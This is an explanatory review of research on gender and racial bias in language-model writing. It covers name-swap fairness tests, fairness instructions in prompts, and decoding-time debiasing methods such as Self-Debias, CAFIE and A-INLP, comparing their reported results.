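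Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to prefer neutral language as a safeguard against bias. The study could not test this plausible explanation, and "it" is also the normal English pronoun for an animal. The researchers chose animals partly because they expected that developers had not adjusted models for this kind of story, as developers probably had for stories about doctors or flight attendants. The earlier results for OLMo 7B fit that idea, since post-training led the model to write about women in most jobs. A correction for stories about people's jobs may not carry over to stories about animals.

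The human writers in this comparison were volunteers who read a data journalism site, so they may not be typical. But their stories show that a writer can leave many animals without a gender and still include a fair number of females.

### When only the user's name changes

Most requests to a chatbot do not mention a social group, but the chatbot may have access to the user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether the name affects the answers. They took the opening messages of about 1.1 million real ChatGPT conversations and had the company's models answer them again under different first names, so the matched prompts differed in almost nothing but the name.

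GPT-4o then acted as the judge. It saw two answers to the same message, without knowing which had gone to a woman's name and which to a man's. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. The final measure is

net rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. Suppose someone asks for "ECE" project ideas, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks between the two at random for everyone, in a quarter of the pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse, so the net rate is zero. If women get education 70 percent of the time and men 40 percent, the first outcome occurs in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of pairs and the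 reverse in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent. The net rate is 30 percent, which equals the gap between the two groups' rates.

For gender, the net rate in a random sample of conversations was below about 0.1 percent of pairs. It was higher for open-ended tasks and highest for writing a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2 percent on stories, while the five newer models stayed below 1 percent on every task. The judge found no significant difference in the quality of the answers, such as their accuracy.

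With GPT-4o mini, net rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations as when it came from a profile the user had filled in. One possible reason is that the model is warned that the profile is irrelevant to nearly all requests.

The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the post-training stage in which a model learns from ratings of its answers. On 19 sets of prompts, mostly tasks that had shown bias, the models' net rates after this stage were typically about a fifth as high as before. In the dialect tests described earlier, by contrast, training with human feedback barely changed the hidden attitudes. Both studies used indirect cues, so post-training can reduce some of the bias that such cues trigger.

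These rates depend on the judge. Its ratings of gender stereotypes agreed closely with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.86). For racial stereotypes, measured by comparing each group's names with white names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names. The judge generally found less stereotyping by race than by gender, but its ratings for race are weaker evidence, particularly for Hispanic users.

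Wording can also tilt steadily even when harmful stereotypes are rare. The judge looked for pairs with an obvious difference, so it would miss a tilt as slight as the one in the bedtime stories. Eloundou and colleagues tested for such tilts separately by asking the judge which of two answers had a given feature more strongly. In stories, the judge picked the answer to the woman's name as more likely to use female pronouns for the main character 52.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

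People from different groups ask about different things and write in different ways, but a test that changes only the user's name cannot detect how a chatbot responds to these differences. Törnberg's audit, in which dialect had far larger effects than names, suggests this could be a serious omission. The name study also covered only English and only the first message of each conversation, and it tested only whether the chatbot was fair to its user. If a user named Lakisha asks for a reference letter for Emily, the study varies only Lakisha's name, so any stereotype about Emily would appear in both letters and the comparison would miss it.

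## Does instructing the model to be fair work?

The easiest remedy, which any chatbot user can try, is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for a fair text. This might work because the model predicts every later token from text that includes the instruction. It samples from p(text | a, instruction) instead of p(text | a), so an instruction, unlike balanced prompts, can change the conditional gap.

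Instructing the model to be fair may not narrow the gap. To even out the invented office's letters, the model would have to use "leader" slightly less often for men and slightly more often for women. But it writes one letter at a time, usually with no record of the others, and a letter about a woman is normal with or without "leader". In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, the difference was about half an agency word per story. An instruction might therefore have no effect, make the word more common for everyone without changing the gap, or overcorrect and reverse the gap.

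### A benchmark for agentic language

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested such an instruction on free text. Their benchmark, Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. A typical prompt is for a biography of Keisha, a 40-year-old Black female chef. The prompts are fully balanced. Each combination of two genders and four racial groups has five names, and every name appears with every age and occupation or, in the reviews, every university department. The models were GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all from 2023 or 2024.

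To score the texts, Wan and Chang trained a classifier to label each sentence as agentic or communal. They had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies in both styles, and 3,724 sentences remained after people checked the labels. The classifier correctly labeled 91.7 percent of the sentences set aside for testing, compared with 66.5 percent for the classifier from the 2023 paper "Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model" and 46.7 percent for matching words against published lists. Sentences that ChatGPT wrote to sound agentic or communal are probably easier to classify than ordinary prose, so accuracy on real letters may be lower. The classifier also has no neutral category, so it has to label even a sentence about where someone lives as agentic or communal.

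Each text then gets a score:

score = percentage of agentic sentences − percentage of communal sentences

The measure of bias is the variance of the average scores across groups. For two groups, this is half the square of the gap between their averages, so doubling the gap quadruples the variance. If texts about men average 60 and texts about women average 50, the gap is 10 and the variance is 50.

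Without any fairness instruction, all three models wrote more agentically about men. The table gives the men's average score minus the women's, with the texts that Wan and Chang used for comparison:

| | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

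Wan and Chang conclude that the models are more biased than people, but only the professor reviews clearly support this. In biographies, only Mistral had a larger gap than the human writers, and the difference was slight. For letters, Wan and Chang could find no public collection written by people, so they compared the models' letters with ones that ChatGPT had written from full biographies for the 2023 study. That comparison may instead suggest that a model shows a smaller gap when it has facts to work with, although the people described were different too.

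The human reviews were also spread very unevenly, with only ten about women in economics. Their average gap is small, but the gaps in individual fields range from 44 points in men's favor in accounting to 21 in women's favor in fine arts.

### Adding the instruction

Wan and Chang then ended each prompt with a request to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". They calculated the variance by gender, by race and by the combination of the two, and averaged the three figures:

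| Model and text | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 50.72 | 29.86 |
| GPT-3.5, professor reviews | 24.58 | 37.55 |
| GPT-3.5, reference letters | 27.91 | 39.10 |
| Mistral, biographies | 50.55 | 24.88 |
| Mistral, professor reviews | 49.36 | 79.40 |
| Mistral, reference letters | 37.53 | 66.91 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 37.11 | 58.90 |
| Llama 3, professor reviews | 92.94 | 14.06 |
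| Llama 3, reference letters | 40.39 | 29.11 |

Bias fell in four cases and rose in five. The average over all nine fell only slightly, from 45.7 to 42.2, but individual cases changed a lot. When the same sentence was added to the same requests for professor reviews, Mistral wrote the most biased texts in the right-hand column and Llama 3 wrote the least biased. Testing the instruction on only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

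With the instruction, the variance fell in seven of the nine cases for gender, five for race, and four for gender and race combined. In GPT-3.5's reference letters, the gender variance dropped from 43.6 to 3.2, which means the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2.5. But the racial variance in the same letters rose from 8.0 to 51.4.

Variance also doesn't show which gender is favored. GPT-3.5's gender variance in professor reviews fell from 22.3 to 15.5, but the gap among white professors went from 5.6 points in men's favor to 16.8 points in women's favor, and the gap among Black professors went from 2.4 points in men's favor to 9.9 in women's. Wan and Chang call this overshooting.

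Because variance is measured in squared units, some of the changes look larger than they are. Mistral's gender variance in professor reviews more than tripled, but the gender gap slightly less than doubled, from about 8.6 points to 15.7. Chance also adds to the variance. Each combination of gender and race has only 75 reviews, and if individual review scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would produce a variance of about 12 between the eight groups. That could account for some of the smaller changes but not the largest.

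Wan and Chang suggest that the models may not understand what fairness in "language agency" means. The phrase is technical, and they tried only this one wording of the instruction. In the published version, Wan and Chang (2025) call such instructions unstable and propose rewriting selected sentences instead.

### Plainer words and newer models

These results may not carry over to current models, because the direction of bias can change from one generation to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a test of 14 models on screening job applications. GPT-3.5 favored white applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. The models from 2024 onward either showed no gap or favored Black applicants (by up to 3.0 points) and women. The test measured screening decisions, not writing, but if a newer model's writing also favors women, an instruction that makes texts about women more agentic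 would widen the gap.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, tested instructions on free text from 23 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each prompt asked for a short story and fixed one attribute of the main character, such as being non-binary, while leaving the rest open. Other models then read the story and recorded what else it revealed about the character. The researchers counted two attributes as associated if the link was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2:

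lift = (share with attribute *b* among characters with attribute *a*) ÷ (share with *b* among all characters)

If 8 percent of all characters worked in the arts but 20 percent of the non-binary ones did, the lift would be 2.5. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated the associations, and the researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

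They then ran 3,555 prompts in three versions: with no fairness instruction, with a request for "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and with a request for an unbiased story that "does not propagate or rely on stereotypes".

| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| No stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Asking the model to be fair had no measurable effect. Telling it not to use stereotypes reduced the total number of associations by 17 percent, far more than chance would explain. That total includes many harmless associations, such as the one between being retired and being over 65. Harmful associations fell by 14 percent, but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were fewer of them, so the test may have been too weak to detect a real reduction. Still, the two percentages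 are so close that the instruction does not seem to have reduced harmful associations more than harmless ones.

This result is more encouraging than those for agentic language, but it concerns which attributes the characters have. Le Jeune and colleagues did not measure how warmly or forcefully the stories describe the characters.

### Roles, drafts and implications

A longer prompt can include more than a request to be fair. *Thinking Fair and Slow* (Furniturewala, Jandial and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of prompt on four older models. The simplest was the statement "the following text is unbiased", which suits models that only continue a text. Another assigned a role with the words "You are an unbiased person". In a third approach, the model wrote a draft, which the software put back into the prompt with a request for an unbiased version. The most elaborate approach added a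 step in which the model saw examples of what a text can imply about a group, then stated what the draft implied.

They tested these prompts on free text by having the models continue openings such as "The woman worked as". A classifier rated each sentence for regard, meaning the respect it shows for the person, which depends partly on things like the person's job. A group's score is

regard = (positive sentences − negative sentences) ÷ all sentences

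The table shows the average size of the gap between women and men, Black and white people, and gay and straight people, where zero is ideal.

| Prompt | GPT-J | Mistral | MPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Announcement | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Role | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Role and draft | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Draft and implication | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

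The elaborate prompts cut the gap by roughly half or more in three models, but Llama 2's gap grew under every method in the table. With 100 sentences per group, chance can easily move a single gap by 0.2, so many of these differences are uncertain. Llama 2's increase to 0.31 is more convincing because all three of its gaps grew in the stereotypical direction.

Furniturewala and colleagues conclude that roles work better than plain instructions, but their follow-up weakens this conclusion. They tried four wordings of each, and both roles and instructions averaged a regard gap of 0.11 across the models, while individual wordings ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. The wording mattered more than whether the prompt used a role or an instruction.

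The elaborate prompts had a more consistent advantage on StereoSet, which compares the probabilities a model gives to ready-made sentences. On this test, the announcement made all four models slightly more stereotypical, while the prompts with an implication brought all four, including Llama 2, closer to neutral. A method can therefore reduce bias in how a model scores ready-made sentences while increasing it in the text the model writes.

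Many newer models reason before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Apsel and Jones found that this greatly reduced bias in a word-sorting task for some models. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning techniques have not yet closed the fairness gap, and cites one test in which models with explicit reasoning were more vulnerable to bias.

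### Names and interviews in place of labels

A user can change how the prompt mentions the group instead of asking the model to be fair. Lutz and colleagues compared nine prompt formats in a study of personas. The prompt could name the group ("a Hispanic woman"), present it like an entry in a form, or only hint at it with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". It could also address the model directly, ask it to think of such a person, or give the details as an interviewee's answers. The idea is that the model may draw on text about the whole group when it sees a label like "Hispanic woman", and on text about individual people when it sees a name.

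In the free-text tests, the models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles. Surnames and the interview format each reduced the number of words that set a group apart, and made that number more even across groups in all five models. When the prompt asked one of the models, OLMo 2 32B, to think of a person and named the group, 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English, but all were in English with the interview format.

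Surnames may reduce stereotyping partly by making the group less clear. Lutz and colleagues found that the models sometimes mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones, and in one case described a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. A model that does not recognize the group avoids stereotyping it, but also fails to produce the Black character the user wanted.

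The survey test gave a different result. It used multiple-choice questions, and the goal was to match the opinions of real people in each group. For OLMo 2 7B, the best model on this test, the interview format brought the answers closer to those of real people when the prompt named the group, but not when it used only a surname.

### Turning the question around

The slant of a question can also affect the answer. "Are men more rational than women?" and "Are women more emotional than men?" draw on the same stereotype, but a model may reject one and accept the other. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, measure this as

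disparity = bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording

Lim and colleagues' method, DeFrame, calls the model four times. The model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite slant, drafts a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer to follow the guideline. They tested DeFrame on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The strongest results come from multiple-choice questions that offer two groups and "unknown" as answers, where "unknown" is correct. DeFrame reduced bias on these questions by 93 percent and the disparity by 92 percent, on average. It also improved both measures on yes-or-no decisions about people, where earlier fairness prompts sometimes made things worse.

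The free-text test used 520 prompts that invite a stereotype, and another model judged whether each response was harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful share fell from 4.7 to 1.7 percent, or from about 25 responses to 9. Telling the model to revise its answer lowered the share to 2.9 percent and the guideline lowered it to 2.4, so the opposite wording accounted for only the drop from 2.4 to 1.7. The disparity fell by less than half, from 3.1 points to 1.7.

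This test shows whether a model agrees with a stereotype in the question. A request for a reference letter contains no claim to reverse. Lim and colleagues did not test whether DeFrame makes letters about women and men more alike.

### Looking up a fairer context

The extra context can also come from a collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches such a collection for passages related to the request and adds them to the prompt, usually to supply facts. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debias RAG*, use it to supply counterexamples to stereotypes. Their software keeps a library of biased statements and finds the ones most similar to the request. It swaps the group terms in them, much as counterfactual data augmentation does, and polishes the result. It then ranks the new passages, along with any ordinary documents, by

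score = θ₁ × (similarity to the request) + θ₂ × (distance from the biased statements)

and adds the best ones to the prompt. The two weights add up to 1, and the software adjusts them as it runs.

On StereoSet, the method moved GPT-2's overall score from 57.6 to 49.7, almost exactly neutral. But the researchers also used StereoSet questions to tune the weights and help build the library of biased statements, so this is not an independent test.

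The free-text results, from a 175-billion-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot 3, are much weaker. On three of five measures, the method did about as well as a plain debiasing prompt. On the other two it did worse than no treatment at all. The bias score for regard was 29.7 percent without treatment, 19.5 with the plain prompt and 33.9 with retrieval. (Self-Debias, which uses a prompt to correct the model's word probabilities, also did worse than no treatment on both.)

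One published example shows how a counterexample can overcorrect. Llama 3 originally continued "My mother came into the house" by saying that she started cooking and cleaning. With the retrieved context, it said that she started drinking beer and playing pool.

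## Can bias be reduced when the next word is chosen?

An instruction changes the text that the model reads, but software can also adjust the probabilities of the next token just before it picks one. Decoding settings already do this crudely in every system, and they can widen or hide the conditional gap even when nobody is trying to correct bias.

### What ordinary settings do to a gap

The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The software then turns the logits, *z*, into probabilities:

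p(w) = exp(z_w ÷ T) / Σ exp(z_v ÷ T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favor the more likely tokens, and in the limit as T approaches 0, the software always picks the most likely one, which engineers call greedy decoding.

Suppose that at some point in a letter only two words are possible. In letters about men, "capable" has a probability of 0.6 and "warm" has a probability of 0.4. In letters about women, these probabilities are reversed.

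| Setting | "Capable", men | "Capable", women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| T = 0.7 | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The model's preferences are the same in all three rows. Greedy decoding can also hide a gap. If "capable" had a probability of 0.9 for men and 0.55 for women, every letter would include "capable", and the 35-point difference would show in the letters only if someone raised the temperature.

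Two other common settings shorten the list of candidates. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.5, the letters in the table would be the same as under greedy decoding.

Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, varied these settings on six models, from GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. They used openings that mentioned Black or white people, ten for each group and topic, and generated 150 continuations of each opening at each setting. Lower temperatures generally went with more toxic and negative text, while changing *k* made no consistent difference. They attribute the effect of temperature to hostile words being among the most likely after such openings, so that a higher temperature shifts some of the probability to less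 likely, neutral words. Higher temperatures also make the text less fluent. Based on human ratings of quality, they recommend a temperature of about 0.7 with top-p.

There were exceptions. With top-p at 0.3, GPT-2's text about Black people became more toxic as the temperature rose. Das and Balke dismissed this and similar results as accidents of sampling, although the results were statistically significant. They also scored the text about each group separately and did not measure the gap between groups, so a setting that made text about both groups equally less hostile would improve their scores without narrowing the gap.

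Das and Balke's most useful result may be that comparing methods at only one setting each can mislead. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-2 was more toxic with top-k at 70 than with top-p at 0.6, but less toxic with top-k at 50. Sheng and colleagues had earlier concluded that beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable, was less biased than top-p. Das and Balke, however, found that GPT-2 was more toxic with a wide beam than at any top-k or top-p setting they tried.

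The settings made little difference to the gender split in OLMo 7B's texts about jobs. Thaler and colleagues describe the two instruction-tuned versions as sensitive to the settings and the base model as stable, but their regression gives little support for that contrast. The settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in each of the three models.

### Self-Debias: asking for bias in order to subtract it

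Temperature never changes which word is likeliest. To lower "warm" and leave "capable" alone, the software needs some way of telling which words carry the bias. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, get this information from the model itself. For each new token, their software runs the model once on the text so far, and once more on the same text after a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". Any word that becomes likelier the second time is suspect:

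Δ(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | bias sentence and text)

If Δ is zero or positive, the word keeps its probability. If Δ is negative, the software multiplies the probability by e^(λΔ), where λ is the strength of the correction. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For example, a model writing a letter about a woman might give "warm" a probability of 0.30 and "capable" 0.20. The bias sentence raises "warm" to 0.50 and lowers "capable" to 0.10. With a strength of 10, the software multiplies the original probability of "warm" by e^(−2), or 0.135, giving about 0.04. "Capable" keeps its original 0.20. If the bias sentence made no other word more likely, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.05 for "warm" and 0.27 for "capable".

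"Warm" was one and a half times as likely as "capable" before the correction and is a fifth as likely after it. Whether that is fairer depends on the word's probability in letters about men, which the formula does not use. If "warm" has a probability of 0.20 for men and the correction leaves it there, the gap changes from 10 points toward women to about 15 points toward men. A strength of about 2.7 would have closed the gap, but calculating it requires the men's figures, and a different word would need a different strength.

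The formula also uses absolute differences in probability. If the bias sentence triples a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.003, the formula lowers the word's original probability by only 2 percent at a strength of 10. The correction is therefore much stronger for common words than for rare ones.

Asking a model directly for unbiased text has drawbacks that Self-Debias tries to avoid by asking for biased text and then steering away from it. Schick and colleagues point out that models of the time often mishandled "not", and that a text introduced as "not racist" is probably connected with racism in some way. A direct instruction also shifts the probability of every word, whereas Self-Debias preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two words it does not mark as potentially biased.

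The method was tested on GPT-2 XL with 1,225 openings that tend to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier checked the model's continuations for six faults, including threats and attacks on someone's identity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary human writing, so lower is better.

| Strength | Texts with a fault (average of six) | Identity attacks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
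| No correction | 39.4% | 18.2% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 20.8% | 9.3% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 17.6% | 6.5% | 21.4 |

People who read a sample of the texts produced at the highest strength rated them slightly more fluent than the originals and found about half as many faults, although the rise in perplexity suggests the texts became less fluent.

A gap between groups is a different problem from hostile language, though. To measure stereotypes, Schick and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is neutral. With the method's strength set to 50, the overall scores of three older models moved 3.3 to 6.7 points closer to neutral. On sexual orientation, all three scores got worse, with one rising from 67.9 to 77.4. Some of those pairs insult gay people in one version and straight people in the other, so the bias sentence can make both versions more likely.

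For each token, the software has to run the model one extra time for every kind of bias. To guard against stereotypes of gender, race and age at once, it runs the model four times per token.

### Two small models as a guide

The bias signal can also come from separate models. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, trained one small model on stereotypical sentences and another on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. At each token, the software adds the difference between their logits to the logits of the main model:

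corrected z = z + α × (z_anti-biased − z_biased)

In terms of probabilities, this is the same as

corrected p ∝ p × (p_anti-biased ÷ p_biased)^α

where ∝ means "before rescaling". Suppose the main model continues "The woman worked as a" with "nurse" at 0.20 and "doctor" at 0.05. If the anti-biased model gives "nurse" half the probability that the biased one does, and gives "doctor" twice the probability, then with α = 1 both words end up at 0.10. Because the correction is a ratio, it can move rare words as much as common ones.

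Tong and colleagues adapted this method from a technique for reducing toxic language, so its effect on bias needed checking. Yang, Yi and colleagues had found in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) that DExperts, a detoxifying method of this type, reduced toxicity more than the other methods they compared but increased the differences between groups.

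In the new version, each small model learned from only about 500 to 1,000 sentences per kind of bias, mostly taken from Reddit. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The word-level gap is the Hellinger distance between the next-word probabilities, *p* and *q*, for two groups:

H = √(1 − Σ √(p(w) × q(w)))

It is multiplied by 100 here, so 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap. Regard again means how much respect a text shows for a person.

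| | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in regard | 1.56 → 1.07 | 1.57 → 0.84 | 6.38 → 3.15 |
| Word-level gap | 19.4 → 25.8 | 10.0 → 28.3 | 10.1 → 23.6 |
| StereoSet score (50 = no preference) | 67.3 → 62.4 | 63.9 → 51.4 | 62.8 → 56.1 |
| Sensible continuations preferred | 94.9% → 92.8% | 92.2% → 88.3% | 92.2% → 84.9% |

Whole texts about different groups became more similar in regard, and the model lost much of its preference for stereotypical sentences. However, the gap between its next-word probabilities for different groups widened, nearly threefold for race. These results come from a single run, and for GPT-2 Medium the word-level gap for gender shrank very slightly, so reducing bias in whole texts does not always increase it at the word level.

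The training sentences may be partly responsible. Tong and colleagues point out that a sentence about a woman who works as a nurse was paired with one about a woman who works as a doctor, never with one about a man who works as a nurse. The small models can learn from this to avoid "nurse", although the aim was to make the word equally likely for everyone.

When the researchers trained the small models on Reddit sentences, GPT-2 Small's gender score on the StereoSet test fell from 62.7 to 58.1. When they trained the small models on StereoSet itself, the score fell to 46.6, past the neutral point. The researchers warn that a correction can fit the test too closely.

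Training each pair of small models took about five minutes, compared with 20 minutes for retraining the main model directly. During generation, however, two small models with 1.2 billion parameters each add roughly three-quarters to the computation of a main model with 3.2 billion, though they would add little to that of a very large one. The small models must share the main model's vocabulary, or the software can't add up the logits.

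### Comparing the groups directly

Neither method so far looks at what the model would write about the other group. Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, make that comparison for every token. Their method, CAFIE (Counterfactually Aware Fair Inference), finds words such as "woman" in the text so far and makes a copy with "man" in their place. It runs the model on both and takes the difference:

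Δ(w) = p(w | original text) − p(w | swapped text)

With one swapped text, the correction simplifies to

corrected p(w) = p(w) × [1 − α × tanh(λΔ(w))]

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the correction can at most remove a word or double its probability. With several swapped texts, as for religion, the software averages the corrections, giving more weight to those from texts where the word's probability differs more. The researchers found that an α of 0.99 worked best, which keeps 1 percent of the original probabilities.

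This looks like exactly what the conditional gap calls for, but the strength λ matters enormously. Suppose "warm" has a probability of 0.30 for women and 0.20 for men. Before rescaling, the formula gives:

| Strength | "Warm", women | "Warm", men |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.40 |

A strength of 2 makes the word equally likely for women and men, while a strength of 1,000 reduces its probability almost to zero for women and doubles it for men. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless recommend values around 1,000, because most of the 50,000 or so tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary have tiny probabilities. By the formula, that strength produces parity for words with a probability of about 0.0005. It overcorrects more common words and undercorrects rarer ones.

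In their tests, CAFIE moved the StereoSet gender score closer to 50 for all three models they tried, and the models became worse at telling sensible continuations from meaningless ones:

| Model | Gender score | Sensible continuations preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 62.7 → 53.3 | 91.0% → 87.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 67.6 → 55.6 | 91.8% → 87.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 69.4 → 58.7 | 93.0% → 84.7% |

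On CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 means no measured bias, CAFIE overshot on gender for Pythia, moving the score from 63.4 to 43.9. Self-Debias overshot on religion in all three models, most of all in GPT-2 Small, where the score went from 62.9 to 37.1. In free text, CAFIE made the sentiment of passages about different groups more even. The standard deviation between groups fell from 0.30 to 0.18 for GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.28 to 0.24 for Pythia.

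Each swapped text needs its own run of the model, and the swaps depend on word lists. The gender list covers only men and women.

The same kind of comparison can also widen a gap to make it easier to find. In *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023) multiply each word's probability by e^(λΔ), with Δ defined as in CAFIE. Words that are more likely in the original text than in the swapped one then become even more likely.

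In one test, the model flan-T5 had to explain why an aspiring doctor had failed a hospital interview. With greedy decoding, it wrote that the doctor was "too nervous" whether the prompt said "his" or "her". At a strength of 50, it wrote that the man lacked "the required skills and experience" and that the woman "wore the wrong outfit to her interview". In a similar test about a software developer, the share of explanations that raters considered biased rose from 10 to 45 percent for Egyptian men's names at a strength of 10, and stayed at zero for American men's names. The model can be pushed into writing such explanations but does not usually write them. Still, greedy decoding would have hidden most of the difference between the groups.

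### Removing the group from the model's summary of the text

Before GPT-2 calculates its logits, it condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces autoregressive iterative nullspace projection (A-INLP), a method that removes the information about gender or religion from that list at every step.

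Their example is a sentence about a person performing surgery. The word "surgery" is a good reason to expect "doctor", and the word "man" is not. Imagine that the list has only two numbers, one for gender and one for the medical setting. Each word has a list of its own, and its logit is the sum of the products:

| | Woman (−2, 3) | Man (2, 3) | Gender removed (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "doctor" (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
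| Logit of "nurse" (−1, 0.5) | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of "doctor" over "nurse" | 8% | 99.6% | 82% |

Setting the first number to zero makes the prediction the same for women and men, and surgery still points to a doctor.

In a real model, no single number holds the gender. The software trains a simple classifier to guess the gender from the whole list, removes the direction that the classifier relied on, and repeats this several times. The result is a fixed matrix, P, which it applies to the list *f* before comparing it with each word's list *e*:

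debiased p(w) ∝ exp(e(w) · P f(text))

Removing too much would damage the text, so the software blends the new probabilities with the old ones:

final p = α × debiased p + (1 − α) × original p

It can set a new α for each token. Among the likely next words, it takes those with a strong link to gender or religion and averages the strength of their links. The higher the average, the higher it sets α. In a sentence about the weather, it would change very little.

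Liang and colleagues measured both local bias, in the next word, and global bias, in whole texts. When GPT-2 continued openings about how people were regarded, debiasing reduced the gap between men and women in the share of negative texts from 16 percentage points to 0.3. For openings about jobs, that gap fell from 8.4 to 3.4, but the gap in positive texts rose from 0.4 to 1.2. Human readers noticed much less change, rating the fairness of texts about religious groups at 3.93 on a five-point scale before debiasing and 4.00 after.

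The method can remove only what its classifier finds. The classifier guessed the gender correctly for 88 percent of simple template sentences but only 64 percent of varied real ones. A better classifier would not fully solve the problem, because its directions may also contain information about the subject of the sentence, which the method would then remove too. The preparation takes time, but afterwards the corrected model generates text as fast as the original.

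All these methods need a setting for how strongly to correct, and a fixed setting is bound to be wrong for some words. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues propose estimating how much the next-word probabilities favor one group and intervening only if the imbalance exceeds a threshold. Their software then adjusts a small set of the model's parameters until the imbalance is below the threshold, which requires some extra training during generation. It minimizes the mutual information between the next token and the group, the same measure used to show how much the word "leader" reveals about gender.

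### A method for instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 dates from 2019. Like most of the other models in these experiments, it was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so the percentages are of historical interest. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, tested two corrections for cases where context in the prompt pushes the model toward a stereotype. The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024.

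The software runs the model with and without that context. The static method subtracts a multiple, γ, of the difference:

corrected z = z_with − γ × (z_with − z_without)

The dynamic method also multiplies the difference for each word by a relevance score. This score is higher when the word's internal representation is more similar to that of the context, so the method should mainly penalize words related to the stereotype. To keep the text fluent, both methods choose only among the 20 tokens that were most likely before the correction.

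Xia converted StereoSet into multiple-choice questions with a stereotypical answer, its opposite and an unrelated one. These are the results for Llama:

| | Stereotype | Opposite | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the context | 61.5% | 36.5% | 1.7% |
| Dynamic method, γ = 5 | 23.4% | 68.4% | 7.6% |
| Context left out | 18.5% | 77.3% | 4.2% |

Among the relevant answers, the share of stereotypical ones fell from 63 percent to 26. Xia treats the opposite answer as the fair one and reports this as a success. By StereoSet's usual standard, where an unbiased model picks stereotypical and opposite answers about equally often, it is a large overshoot. Leaving out the context did better on Xia's own measure, and it needs one run of the model for each token, while the method needs two.

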